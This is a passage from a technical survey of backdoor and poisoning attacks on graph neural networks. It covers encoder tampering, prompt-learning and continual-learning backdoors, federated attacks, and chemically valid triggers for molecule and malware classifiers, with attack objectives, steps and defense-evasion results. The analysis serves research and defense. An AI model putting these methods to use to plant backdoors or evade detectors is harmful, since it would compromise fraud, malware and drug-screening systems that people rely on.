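| Poisoning | 95.9% | 94.3% | 73.3% | 100% | 97.1% | 30% |
| Crafting | 95.8% | 97.2% | 100% | 83.3% | 100% | 1% |
| Natural backdoor | 98.3% | 97.1% | 92.3% | 82.6% | 100% | 15% |

The flipping rate is a much better measure here than the attack success rate (ASR). When the researchers poisoned DBLP with a trigger copied from an ordinary node, the ASR was 88.2 percent and the flipping rate was zero.

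The last row of the table is a control for the first. On Cora, a trigger optimized against an untouched encoder worked slightly better than the poisoning attack while changing half as many features, so it is unclear how much the poisoning was needed. Both triggers would also be easy to notice. Changing 30 percent of Cora's features means changing up to about 430 words, far more than an average paper contains.

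Tampering with the encoder seems to give the attacker an advantage, because a trigger that changed about 14 words was enough. Small triggers are weaker without tampering. On BlogCatalog, the natural backdoor's ASR fell from 92 to 57 percent when the attacker could change only 4 percent of the features instead of 15. But tampering also lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on Cora and 5.5 on CiteSeer, which a user who knew the original encoder's accuracy might notice.

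The crafting attack kept more than 80 percent of its original ASR in 23 of 30 tests where the attacker and victim used different contrastive methods. Natural backdoors transferred less well, as expected of triggers fitted to one encoder.

Existing defenses did not stop GCBA reliably. Randomly deleting a small part of the graph lowered the poisoning attack's ASR, but deleting more raised it again because fewer genuine neighbors remained to dilute the effect of the surviving triggers. Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes gave some protection against triggers that changed few features but failed against those that changed more.

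### Prompts on a frozen encoder

Graph prompt learning adapts an encoder without changing its weights. The user has a few labeled examples and trains a small set of extra numbers, called a prompt, for each new task. In a method called ProG, the prompt is a small graph of learned nodes that the user inserts into every input. In GraphPrompt, it is a vector p that rescales each node's representation before pooling:

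$$h_G = \text{Readout}\bigl(\{\,p \odot h_v : v \in V\,\}\bigr)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. With p = (0.5, 2), a node at (2, 1) moves to (1, 2). The same encoder can therefore emphasize different features for different tasks.

Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, attacked this arrangement with CrossBA. Their attacker controls all of the pretraining but knows nothing about the later task, including its data, its classes and the prompt method. GCBA's attacker can aim at known members of the target class, but CrossBA's attacker has none. The attack therefore uses the embedding of the trigger itself as the destination:

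$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\text{sim}\bigl(E(G \oplus g),\, E(g)\bigr) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\text{sim}\bigl(E(G \oplus g),\, E(G)\bigr)$$

Here E is the encoder, and the trigger g is a triangle of nodes attached to a random node of the graph G. The first term pulls the embedding of every triggered graph toward the trigger's embedding, and the second pushes it away from the clean graph's embedding. Other terms preserve the encoder's ordinary embeddings and make the trigger's features resemble those of the node it attaches to.

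The attacker cannot choose the target class in advance, which is a serious limitation for someone with a particular goal. The target is whichever class the user's classifier assigns to the trigger's region. In a fraud detector with two classes, the trigger might mark a payment as legitimate or as fraudulent, and the attacker would have to test the finished system to find out which.

In the next table, the encoder is a graph transformer pretrained on a network of Amazon products, and the user adapts it to classify papers in Cora. In the adapted version of GCBA, the attacker no longer knows the target class and has to guess a destination embedding by clustering the pretraining data.

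| Prompt method | Accuracy, clean encoder | Adapted GCBA: accuracy, ASR | CrossBA: accuracy, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProG | 73% | 34%, 0% | 73%, 100% |
| GraphPrompt | 71% | 57%, 2% | 72%, 99% |
| ProG with meta-learning | 90% | 83%, 52% | 90%, 100% |

CrossBA's ASR was at least 87 percent in every test, including those where pretraining and the later task used different datasets or classes, or where one involved whole graphs and the other single nodes. The tampered encoder's accuracy was at most 6 points below a clean encoder's. Accuracy varies a lot with so few labeled examples, and in some tests the tampered encoder beat the clean one by 15 or 16 points, so a user could hardly detect a small loss.

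Lyu and colleagues argue that prompts make backdoors transfer better, because a prompt makes the new data look more like the pretraining data to the encoder. They support this with an upper bound on the backdoor's loss that falls as this similarity rises. But a drop in the upper bound does not prove that the loss itself falls, and this bound is very loose. For a graph with ten nodes, one part of it is about 228 times the product of two constants describing the encoder and the features, while the similarity can change that part by at most about 4. In their experiments, changing the number of prompt nodes had little effect on the attack.

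The CrossBA paper tests only one defense, which deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, and the ASR stayed above 70 percent. A better defense might look for very different graphs with almost the same embedding, since CrossBA deliberately creates this similarity. GCleaner exploits this kind of similarity in GTA, but it repairs the encoder's weights, which users of prompt learning normally leave unchanged.

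An attacker can also target the prompt. According to Liu and Li, the attack in *Trojan Prompt Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2024) leaves the pretrained encoder clean, optimizes triggers together with the small task-specific parts, and is designed to resist later fine-tuning. A clean encoder would therefore not protect a user who obtained a prompt from such an attacker.

### One trigger library for several training methods

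An attacker who only poisons data may not know whether the victim will use supervised, contrastive or prompt learning. Liu and Li's cross-paradigm attack, CP-GBA, addresses this with the stored library of subgraphs described earlier. To build the library, the attacker follows these steps:

1. Sample small subgraphs around labeled members of the target class, group them by their embeddings, and keep a representative of each group.
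2. Attach these triggers to some nodes and train a prompt and a classifier on top of a frozen encoder.
3. Hold the prompt and classifier fixed, and adjust the stored triggers so that more nodes end up in the target class. A penalty discourages links between dissimilar nodes.

The attacker alternates between the last two steps. The table gives the ASR averaged over the three training methods, first without a defense and then with RIGBD.

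| Dataset | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 63%, 21% | 44%, 22% | 96%, 89% |
| Pubmed | 70%, 39% | 67%, 45% | 96%, 90% |
| Facebook | 65%, 47% | 48%, 39% | 94%, 88% |
| OGB-arxiv | 70%, 42% | 73%, 60% | 92%, 91% |

The trigger library may matter more than the prompts used to optimize it. When the attacker optimized the stored triggers with an ordinary supervised GCN instead, the average ASR on Cora was still 84 percent, compared with 96 percent for the best prompt method. This may be partly because the triggers start as real pieces of the target class and so contain evidence for it. A clean model might respond to them too, but the main experiments do not test this.

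Some of the averages also include models that barely worked. With prompt learning, accuracy on Cora was 34 percent. For contrastive learning on Pubmed, GTA's ASR is 31.5 percent in one table and 100 percent in another. Where it is 100 percent, accuracy had fallen from 84 to 20 percent, so the model had probably put every node in the target class. The 100 percent figure inflates GTA's average.

In every test, the victim trains on the poisoned graph, so the results show that the triggers transfer between training methods, but not that a backdoor survives further training on clean data.

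### Continual learning

In continual learning, a model trains on a series of tasks, and training on each new task tends to erase what it learned from earlier ones. Developers counter this by replaying stored examples from earlier tasks, penalizing changes to important weights or freezing parts of the network. *BadGCL* exploits these protections. Li and colleagues argue that if the trigger and the first task require similar weights, protecting the first task also protects the backdoor.

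They first tested eight earlier graph attacks on CoraFull, poisoning only the first of 35 tasks. Each attack began with an ASR of at least 99 percent. The table shows some results after the last task for a system that replays stored information. P-Trojan, which they adapted to graphs, was designed to survive the fine-tuning of language models.

| Attack | ASR, task known | Accuracy, task known | ASR, task unknown | Accuracy, task unknown |
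|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.8% | – | 78.1% |
| SBA | 55.4% | 72.5% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| GTA | 49.8% | 72.6% | 3.1% | 16.4% |
| UGBA | 54.5% | 84.8% | 3.1% | 15.9% |
| SPEAR | 52.3% | 84.8% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| P-Trojan | 89.4% | 85.3% | 67.9% | 58.7% |
| *BadGCL* | 99.5% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 77.9% |

When the task is known, the model chooses between two classes, so an ASR of about 50 percent is no better than guessing. The older backdoors had therefore essentially disappeared. But the models had also lost much of what they had learned legitimately. When the task was unknown, accuracy fell from 78 percent to between 14 and 19 percent for all eight attacks. A few poisoned examples in the first task should not make a model forget the 34 clean tasks that follow, so the attacks may have faded partly because the whole system broke down. When the task was known, the collapse was much milder for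 UGBA and SPEAR, but their backdoors still faded.

#### How the trigger persists

In *BadGCL*, the attacker trains a clean model on the first task, freezes its weights, and optimizes a small subgraph trigger. The attacker then briefly fine-tunes the model on poisoned data and hands it over. The trigger optimization includes two objectives besides the usual loss for reaching the target class.

The gradient objective has the same form as the contrastive loss. Let b be the gradient of the loss on triggered nodes, c the gradient on the clean first task, and $c_r$ the gradients on random samples of that task's clean data. The attacker minimizes

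$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(b,\,c)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(b,\,c)/\tau} + \sum_r e^{\cos(b,\,c_r)/\tau}}$$

which is meant to make the update that teaches the trigger point the same way as the update that teaches the first task.

The explanation is not entirely convincing. After training on the first task, c should be close to zero, so its direction may be mostly noise. The random samples come from the same task as c, so the loss also pushes b away from estimates of the gradient that b is supposed to match. The attack persisted only weakly without this objective, so the objective does have an effect, but perhaps not for the stated reason.

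The propagation objective concerns the trigger's effect in each layer. Let $r^{(k)}$ be the change that the trigger causes in a node's representation after k layers. The attacker penalizes

$$\left\lVert \frac{r^{(k)}}{\lVert r^{(k)}\rVert} - \frac{r^{(1)}}{\lVert r^{(1)}\rVert}\right\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\bigl(\lVert r^{(k)}\rVert - \lVert r^{(1)}\rVert\bigr)^2$$

If the change is (3, 4) after one layer and (0, 5) after two, its length stays the same but its direction shifts, so the penalty is 0.4. Removing this objective lowered the final ASR from 99.5 to 95.8 percent when the task was known and from 98.7 to 92.5 percent when it was unknown.

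The attack may persist for a simpler reason. The attacker optimizes the trigger to fool a clean model of the first task, as in an evasion attack, so the trigger could keep working for as long as the model remembers the target class, even without a planted backdoor. The main results don't include the ASR for a model that was never poisoned, so they don't rule this out.

#### Robustness and defenses

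*BadGCL*'s final ASR was above 95 percent in all the main tests, which used three datasets and covered systems that used replay or penalties on weight changes. Accuracy was at most 2.4 points below that of an unpoisoned system. Changing the order of the tasks made little difference. The ASR rose again when training later returned to the first task, though it is unclear whether the returning data still contained poisoned examples.

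None of the five defenses Li and colleagues tested removed the backdoor. The results for A2GBD and outlier detection appear earlier. With the task unknown, the ASR was still 94.2 percent under RIGBD, 96.3 percent under a continual-learning defense called AACL, and 98.5 percent under AGNNCert, a certified defense. The penalty on the trigger's number of edges made the most difference against RIGBD, which lowered the ASR to 69.8 percent when the attacker left the penalty out.

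### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

The evidence suggests that later training does not remove a backdoor if the encoder stays frozen. A new classifier or prompt changes how the system uses the embeddings, but the encoder still maps triggered inputs to the same region of the embedding space. GCBA survived the training of new classifiers, and CrossBA survived three prompt methods on tasks its attacker had never seen. Later training could defeat such an attack only by giving that region a label that doesn't help the attacker, and any label the region receives counts as a success under CrossBA's measure.

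It is less certain whether backdoors survive when the whole encoder is retrained. Backdoors that were not designed to last can fade over many clean updates, as the eight older attacks did on CoraFull. *BadGCL* shows that fading is not guaranteed, at least in systems built to preserve old behavior. Its theoretical bound on the backdoor's loss grows with the total distance that later training moves the weights, so the case for persistence is strongest when the model changes little. None of these experiments tests the most common alternative, in which a user downloads a tampered encoder and retrains all its weights on one clean task with no protection against forgetting.

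The fine-pruning tests in *BadImplant* suggest that a short round of retraining on clean graphs is a weak defense. Clean data contains no triggers, so retraining on it does little directly to weaken the model's response to them. GCleaner supplies the missing triggers by reconstructing them.

A user who distrusts a downloaded encoder can pretrain a new one, which removes any backdoor that existed only in the old weights. This does not help if the training graph is poisoned. It also may not protect against GCBA's natural backdoors, because an attacker with access to the new encoder can search for a trigger that works on it.

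## Federated graph learning

Banks that want a shared fraud detector may be unable to pool their customers' records, and drug companies may not want to reveal their molecules. Federated learning lets such organizations, called clients, train one model without exchanging data. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own graphs and returns the new weights, and the server averages them:

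$$w_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_t^{(i)}$$

where n is the number of clients in the round and $w_t^{(i)}$ contains the weights from client i.

The server has no access to the clients' graphs, so it cannot search them for triggers as the defenders in earlier sections could. A malicious client can poison its own data freely, but averaging across clients dilutes its influence on the model.

### How averaging dilutes an update

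Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious and all 20 take part in every round. One weight starts at 0 and must reach 1 for the backdoor to work. The malicious clients always return 1, and the honest clients leave the weight as they received it. The first average is 4/20, or 0.2. The second is (16 × 0.2 + 4 × 1)/20, or 0.36. After ten rounds, the weight reaches 0.89, compared with 0.40 if only one client is malicious.

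Training by honest clients may also reduce the weight. If every honest client shrinks it by 10 percent per round, the weight levels off at 0.71 with four malicious clients and 0.34 with one.

The attackers can avoid the wait by scaling up their updates. If all four return 5 instead of 1, the average reaches 1 in the first round. A lone attacker would have to return 20. Such large updates are easy to spot, and if the server clips every update to a size of 1, the first average with four attackers falls back to 0.2. Clipping does not stop attackers who send ordinary-sized updates round after round.

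### One trigger or several parts

In a centralized attack, every malicious client plants the same trigger. In a distributed attack, each plants its own smaller trigger, and the attacker combines them at test time.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared centralized and distributed attacks on graph classification in *More is Better (Mostly)*. They used the molecule dataset NCI1, a protein dataset and TRIANGLES, which contains 45,000 synthetic graphs in ten classes. Most tests had five clients, with classes distributed unevenly among them. Each part of the distributed trigger was a random subgraph with SBA's default size and density. Malicious clients poisoned 20 percent of their graphs and did not scale their updates.

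The distributed attack used two or three malicious clients, while the centralized attack used one, which planted all the parts of the trigger together. The distributed attack had a similar or higher ASR in almost every test. For a GAT on NCI1, its ASR was 17.5 percentage points higher with two malicious clients and 20.7 points higher with three.

Both attacks were much weaker with 100 clients. The table shows the ASR on TRIANGLES when the distributed attack controlled 20 of them.

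| Architecture | Centralized, 1 malicious client | Distributed, 20 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| GAT | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 5.5% | 20.5% |

The centralized attack's trigger was also impractical in this test. Its twenty parts of about four nodes each total about 80 nodes, but the average graph in TRIANGLES has 21.

Xu and colleagues explain that more local models learn the trigger in a distributed attack. This attack also poisons more graphs, so the comparison does not show that dividing the trigger helps.

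Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, used 875 federated training runs on images to separate the effect of adding attackers from the effect of dividing the trigger. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the setup. With the number of attackers fixed and both versions tuned equally, dividing the trigger changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. The gains came mostly when the parts were far apart, at the corners of the image. Graph attacks usually scatter their parts at random, so dividing the trigger might help there too, but the study did not test graphs.

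In most of the 2022 graph experiments, a single part of the trigger activated the backdoor about as well as the whole trigger. This often happened even in the centralized attack, which had planted only the whole trigger. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns each part separately because the parts are scattered around the graph. A simpler explanation is that, as with SBA, the model responds to any random subgraph of roughly the right size and density, and the parts are all similar in both. The malicious clients may in effect have been planting the same trigger several times.

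### Learning where to put the trigger

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, replaced the random subgraphs with learned ones. In their attack, Opt-GDBA, each malicious client trains its own trigger generator, which works in three steps:

1. **Score the nodes.** One small network scores each node from the graph's edges and another from its features. The node's importance is the product of the two scores, so a node with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.45.
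2. **Choose the location.** The simpler version takes the four highest-scoring nodes. The other groups nodes with similar scores and takes the group with the highest average, up to five nodes.
3. **Choose the shape.** Two more networks compute the edges among the chosen nodes and their new features. An edge exists if its value is at least 0.5. The client's index also enters the calculation, so that different clients produce different triggers.

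In each round, the client trains its copy of the shared model on clean and triggered graphs, then adjusts the generator so that this copy assigns more triggered graphs to the target class. The client sends only the model to the server. At test time, the attacker connects all the chosen nodes to one another.

The experiments used 40 clients, or 20 for the small molecule dataset MUTAG, and the server picked half of them at random in each round. By default, 20 percent of clients were malicious and poisoned half their graphs. The last column gives the ASR when only one client was malicious and poisoned 10 percent of its graphs.

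| Dataset | Random, shared | Random, distributed | Learned, four nodes | Learned, up to five nodes | Learned, one malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 57% | 63% | 99% | 99% | 74% |
| MUTAG | 48% | 52% | 85% | 95% | 76% |
| PROTEINS | 33% | 51% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| DD (proteins) | 33% | 40% | 78% | 86% | 67% |
| COLLAB | 37% | 54% | 84% | 86% | 70% |
| Reddit threads | 40% | 57% | 89% | 90% | 72% |

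Learned triggers raised the ASR by 30 to 46 points over random distributed ones, while accuracy fell by at most 3 points. On Bitcoin, fully learned four-node triggers reached an ASR of 99 percent, compared with 81 percent with a random location, 77 percent with a random shape and 63 percent with both random. The learned triggers could also change node features, while the random ones only rewired edges, so part of the gain may come from the feature changes.

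The first two columns are not enough to tell whether dividing the trigger helps. Yang and colleagues matched the attacks by their total number of trigger edges. The shared trigger had six edges and each distributed trigger had four, so the shared attack would have only two-thirds as many malicious clients. The shared attack's 33 percent on PROTEINS and DD is also close to the 27 percent of ordinary graphs that a clean model misclassified.

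The size of the combined trigger also matters. The random distributed attack in the table used a four-node trigger at test time. When Yang and colleagues instead joined all the parts, as in the 2022 experiments, the attack's ASR rose from 40–63 percent to 58–85 percent.

The last column raises doubts about how much of Opt-GDBA's success comes from a backdoor. On Bitcoin, each client had about 11 training graphs, so the lone attacker poisoned about one. The attacker took part in only some rounds, and in those the server averaged its update with those of 19 honest clients. It is hard to see how so little poisoning could plant a backdoor that works 74 percent of the time. The generator trains against a copy of the shared model, so its triggers may work largely as an evasion attack, which the main experiments do not rule out.

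Another 200 rounds of training on clean graphs lowered the ASR of four-node triggers by at most 7 points. The ASR of five-node triggers planted by 30 percent of clients fell further, to between 60 and 77 percent. Because this training updated the whole network, the results are some evidence that a backdoor can survive full retraining, but an evasion attack could also persist in this way. Removing 10 percent of the model's weights had little effect on the ASR, and removing 20 percent severely damaged accuracy.

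### Defenses at the server

A server can compare the clients' updates and discard, shrink or outvote the unusual ones. But updates from honest clients also differ when one client has mostly enzymes and another mostly other proteins. In a test where each client held graphs of only one class, Opt-GDBA still had an attack success rate of 85 to 98 percent with triggers of up to five nodes. Yang and colleagues did not test filters at the server. They proposed a certified defense that votes over pieces of each test graph.

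The 2022 experiments tested FoolsGold, a defense that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, on the assumption that malicious clients share a goal while honest clients have different data. On NCI1 and the protein dataset, it had little effect on either attack. On TRIANGLES, it raised the centralized attack's ASR against GraphSAGE by about 20 points and lowered accuracy by more than 20. The lone attacker's update was unlike the others, so FoolsGold gave it more weight and the honest clients less. FoolsGold did not reduce the weight of distributed attackers because their different triggers produced dissimilar updates.

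*Unveiling the Threat* (Xu, Koffas and Picek, 2024) tested two more defenses. With robust learning rate, the server checks whether each client's update would raise or lower each weight, and reverses the step when too few clients agree. Suppose it requires a margin of three among five clients. If three updates would raise a weight and two would lower it, the server lowers it. Such splits could be common when clients' data vary, even if none of it is poisoned. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent on NCI1 and the protein dataset, which is no better than guessing between two classes. The ASR fell by up to 60 points on the protein dataset but rose on TRIANGLES.

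The evidence on the other defense, FLAME, is less clear. FLAME groups similar updates, discards outliers, clips the rest and adds noise. Xu and colleagues found that, for GCN and GAT, it lowered the ASR by around 10 points on NCI1 and the protein dataset, and to almost zero on TRIANGLES. For GraphSAGE, the ASR rose and accuracy fell sharply. However, a revised version of the 2022 paper says a programming mistake made its original finding against FLAME wrong. It is unclear whether the 2024 tests used the corrected code.

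Filters did much better in the image experiments, even though the clients also had uneven shares of each class. On two simple image datasets, FLAME and two other filters kept the ASR below 3 percent. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, the ASR with these filters was 9 to 28 percent for a shared trigger and 3 to 9 percent for a divided one. Clipping with added noise was much weaker, with ASRs of 71 and 61 percent respectively.

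The share of malicious clients may explain much of the difference from the graph results. Only 4 of 100 clients were malicious in the image tests, compared with 2 or 3 of 5 in most of the distributed graph attacks. A filter that relies on an honest majority cannot be expected to work when the attacker controls most of the clients. Differences between honest clients' graphs may still matter, but these experiments do not isolate their effect.

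Two defenses try to repair the shared model instead of rejecting clients. *MultiKD* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) uses several client models as teachers for the shared model and aligns their attention maps, which record what each model focuses on. It reports an ASR of at most 8 percent on four datasets, with a performance loss of at most 5 percent. *Fend for Yourself!* (Zhu, Mao et al., 2026) uses a trusted reference, updated during training, to keep the shared model from absorbing the backdoor. It reports ASRs below 10 percent.

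### When clients hold parts of one graph

In node classification, each client may hold a piece of one large graph, such as a regional part of a social network. *FedLSG* (2026) describes an attacker who adds a trigger subgraph to one client's piece. Message passing spreads the trigger's features at most K edges within that piece, but averaging the clients' weights can spread the backdoor to every client.

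*Bkd-FedGNN* (2023), a benchmark, measured how well backdoors spread. Most attacks on node classification had an attack success rate (ASR) above 90 percent, and the best attack on graph classification reached 82 percent. The reported rates for honest clients were lower, at 25 percent for node classification and 62 percent for graph classification. An attacker targeting other organizations' models may therefore succeed much less often than the headline ASR suggests. Liu (2025) extended the benchmark to 13 datasets and more than 8,000 tests.

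Clients can also hold different information about the same nodes, a setting called vertical federated learning. For example, a bank and a retailer may share customers but record different features, and only the bank may know which customers committed fraud. *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, presents an attack for participants who cannot see the labels. It uses triggers that extend over several hops, and the attacker needs to know only four nodes in the target class. Keeping labels private therefore does not rule out a backdoor if the attacker can identify a few members of the target class by other means.

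## Molecules, malware and circuit designs: triggers that must remain valid

Many graphs do not correspond to any molecule, program or chip that could exist. An attacker who creates such a graph may fool a model in an experiment but has nothing to submit to a real system. Most of the attacks described so far edit the graph directly and do not address this problem.

### Editing the graph or the object

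In a graph-space attack, the attacker edits the graph that the model receives. In an input-space attack, the attacker edits the original object, such as an app, and software then converts it into a graph. Xi and colleagues discuss this distinction in their work on GTA. Write π for the conversion and G′ for the graph with the trigger. The attacker needs an object x′ such that

$$\pi(x') = G' \quad\text{and}\quad \rho(x') = 1$$

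where ρ equals 1 if the object is valid and still does what the attacker needs.

| Object | Nodes and edges | An edit that breaks it | What the attacker must preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android app | Methods and the calls between them | Deleting a necessary call | The malicious behavior |
| Molecule | Atoms and bonds | Giving a carbon atom a fifth bond | The property the attacker wants |
| Circuit | Operations and the data they pass on | Letting two gates drive one wire | The circuit's function |
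| Bitcoin transaction | Transactions and flows of money | Changing a past payment | The illicit payment |

If the rules can also be checked on the graph, the attacker can limit the trigger to permitted edits. This is not always possible. For example, an attacker cannot tell from the tree structure of a malicious PDF whether the file can still make its network connections. Xi and colleagues suggest that the attacker could then modify the file itself, test the result and learn from each attempt. Dong and colleagues' constraints on feature triggers, such as keeping an atomic number whole, are much weaker because they apply only to the numbers in the graph.

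### Malware and fraud

Deleting a call can break an app, but adding a call with no effect is usually harmless. Xi and colleagues tested GTA on Android apps under two rules:

- The attacker may add calls only from methods under their control. These calls may go to other such methods or to methods of the app that only read data.
- The attacker may raise the counts of 15 kinds of instructions, which are among each method's features, but may not lower them.

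The attacker converts an app into a call graph, inserts the trigger and rebuilds the app. The table compares the attack success rate with and without the rules.

| What the attacker may change | ASR, any graph edit | ASR, working apps only |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Calls and instruction counts | 100% | 96.2% |

The rules therefore lowered the attack success rate by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points when the attacker changed only calls and by 1.9 when they also changed instruction counts.

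The researchers also installed rebuilt apps on an Android device, confirmed that the added calls were still there, and ran the methods that contained them. They found no crashes or errors, though they do not say how many apps they checked. They acknowledge that a defender might find and remove the added calls by decompiling the app.

Later work on graph-based malware detectors has mostly concerned evasion attacks. *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (2023) describes one that, in a test on 30,000 apps, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on call graphs and up to 100 percent of the time with real apps. *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025) presents another that keeps every original call and adds only calls from a list of valid ones. Both attacks support the view that the need to keep an app running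 usually doesn't stop an attacker, though neither plants a backdoor.

In fraud detection, an attack is limited mainly by what the attacker controls. In the Bitcoin test of SBA, Zhang and colleagues represent each transaction as a small graph containing it and the transactions that exchange money with it directly. Rewiring this graph means adding and deleting flows of money. Past transactions on the real network are permanent, so a criminal could only make new payments. The high ASR in that experiment therefore does not show that a criminal could carry out the attack.

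### The checks a molecule must pass

Chemistry databases usually store a molecule as a line of text, often in a notation called SMILES. Software such as RDKit parses the text, checks that the molecule is possible and builds the graph.

Carbon, for example, forms four bonds. In neopentane, written `CC(C)(C)C`, a central carbon atom is bonded to four others. Molecular graphs usually leave out hydrogen, so this graph has five nodes. If an attacker attaches a one-carbon trigger to the central atom, the molecule is written `CC(C)(C)(C)C`, the central carbon has five bonds, and RDKit rejects it as invalid. If the attacker attaches the trigger to an outer carbon instead, it replaces one of that carbon's three hydrogens, and the result, `CCC(C)(C)C`, is a real compound. Both edited graphs have six nodes and five edges, and a graph neural network would accept either as input.

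Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, turned such checks into a protocol called ChemGuard. A record contains a text string s, a graph G and a label. ChemGuard admits it only if

$$\phi(s) \ne \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Topo}(\phi(s)) = \text{Topo}(G)$$

Here φ is the chemistry software, which returns a graph, or nothing (∅) if the molecule is impossible. Topo lists the atoms, the bonds and each bond's type. The second condition stops an attacker from submitting a valid string with a tampered graph. A system that always builds its graphs from the strings meets this condition automatically.

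The researchers tested four earlier attacks on models that predict whether a molecule enters the brain (BBBP), whether it blocks a particular enzyme (BACE), its side effects (SIDER) and its toxicity (Tox21). For a fair test, they added a step that tries to make each edit valid, for example by choosing atoms with room for another bond. ChemGuard still rejected between 74 and 95 percent of the poisoned molecules on average, though the rates varied widely between runs.

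The next table gives the ASR on a GCN without and then with ChemGuard. The attacker tried to poison 10 percent of the training data, and a triggered test molecule that failed the checks counted as a failed attack. ChemBack is the researchers' own attack.

| Dataset | Poisons admitted, earlier attacks | GTA | Motif-Backdoor | UGBA | DPGBA | ChemBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 8–13% | 73%, 54% | 72%, 46% | 61%, 48% | 69%, 53% | 69%, 69% |
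| BACE | 10–17% | 48%, 27% | 83%, 13% | 67%, 15% | 56%, 16% | 99%, 99% |
| SIDER | 5–11% | 66%, 50% | 83%, 51% | 86%, 53% | 50%, 45% | 99%, 99% |
| Tox21 | 24–26% | 43%, 17% | 96%, 25% | 97%, 23% | 53%, 18% | 82%, 82% |

ChemGuard clearly blocks many poisoned molecules, but its effect on ASR is less certain. On Tox21, Motif-Backdoor and UGBA still succeeded 95 to 96 percent of the time against four other architectures with the checks in place. Since rejected test molecules count as failures, at least 95 percent of the triggered test molecules must have passed the checks. Only about a quarter of the poisoned training molecules passed, although the attacker edited both sets in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many test molecules passed, so this gap remains unexplained.

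A molecule's validity also does not depend on the network that classifies it, so rejected test molecules cannot be the main reason for the low ASRs on the GCN. The GCN may have needed more poisoned examples than the other networks to learn the trigger.

### A trigger made of real chemistry

ChemBack attaches a small chemical group to each molecule by a single bond. The attacker needs no surrogate model and proceeds as follows:

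1. Collect candidate groups from the training molecules, possibly favoring rare ones.
2. Find atoms on the group and on the host molecule that can each give up a hydrogen, and join them.
3. Discard any result that fails ChemGuard.
4. Choose the group that makes the results most similar to real members of the target class.
5. Add it to molecules from other classes, change their labels to the target class, and reuse it at test time.

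To compare molecules, the attacker computes a fingerprint for each, a list of 2,048 bits that records which small patterns of atoms it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two fingerprints u and v is

$$\text{Tan}(u, v) = \frac{|u \wedge v|}{|u \vee v|}$$

or the number of patterns they share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 30 patterns, another has 40 and they share 20, the similarity is 20/50, or 0.4. Even an exhaustive search for the best group took less than two seconds on each of the four datasets.

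The attack also worked on two much larger collections, with ASRs of 92 and 93 percent, and on GROVER, a large pretrained model, with ASRs of 79 to 99 percent. Using two other chemistry programs for the checks made little difference. On the GCN, clean accuracy fell by 5.3 points on BBBP and by at most 2.5 on the other three datasets.

The similarity step mainly helps the attacker avoid detection. Without it, ChemBack's ASR on BBBP was almost unchanged at 69 percent, but Spectral Signatures, a defense that removes training examples with unusual learned representations, lowered the ASR to 31 percent. With the similarity step, the ASR under this defense stayed at 69 percent. RIGBD, the best of the five defenses in the main comparison, still left ASRs of 61 percent on BBBP and 93 percent on SIDER.

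Ordinary chemical statistics would not reveal the poisoned molecules either. On Tox21, their averages for ten properties, including ring count and electric charge, were within 0.16 standard deviations of the averages for real target-class molecules.

All of ChemBack's poisoned molecules pass ChemGuard because the attacker discards the failures before submitting anything. An attacker using GTA could do the same, since the chemistry software is public. At an admission rate of 8 percent, this would take about 12 attempts for each poisoned molecule. The comparison therefore exaggerates ChemBack's advantage during training. At test time, however, a GTA attacker still could not replace a molecule that was unable to carry the trigger.

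It is also unclear how many of ChemBack's reported successes are real prediction errors. Attaching a chemical group creates a different molecule, which may differ in toxicity, but the experiments keep the original label without testing the new compound. If the group made a toxic molecule harmless, a prediction of "harmless" would be correct but would still count as a successful attack. The main tests also do not report how a clean model responds to these triggers, even though the attacker chooses them to resemble the target class.

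A molecule that passes ChemGuard may still be impossible to make. Nguyen and colleagues note that real screening may include tests of whether a compound can be synthesized, rules from medicinal chemistry, and expert review. Their attack has not been tested against these checks.

#### Backdoors in molecule generators

A backdoor can also target a model that designs molecules. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (Wang, Karim and colleagues, 2025) attacked generators that start from a random graph and refine it step by step. The trigger was three oxygen atoms joined by triple bonds, which would give the middle atom six bonds instead of the usual two. The attacker fine-tunes the generator and controls the random starting graph.

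On three datasets, 85 to 100 percent of the molecules generated from the attacker's starting distribution were invalid. The researchers counted invalid molecules as successes, so an ordinary validity check would discard every successful output. On the two larger datasets, a clean generator also produced 15 to 17 percent invalid molecules. A more dangerous attack would have to produce molecules that are valid but harmful. Wang and colleagues also tried chemically valid triggers, but the main experiments do not measure harm.

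### Turning a circuit into a graph

Chip companies often buy parts of a design from outside suppliers, who could hide a hardware Trojan, a malicious change that leaks secrets or disrupts the chip. GNN4TJ uses a graph neural network to classify a design as infected or Trojan-free. A related tool, GNN4IP, compares two designs to detect copying.

Both tools can convert a design's code into a data-flow graph. The graph's nodes are signals and operations, such as AND or XOR, and its edges show which values depend on which others. In the graph for an 8-bit adder, for instance, edges connect each output through the addition to the two inputs.

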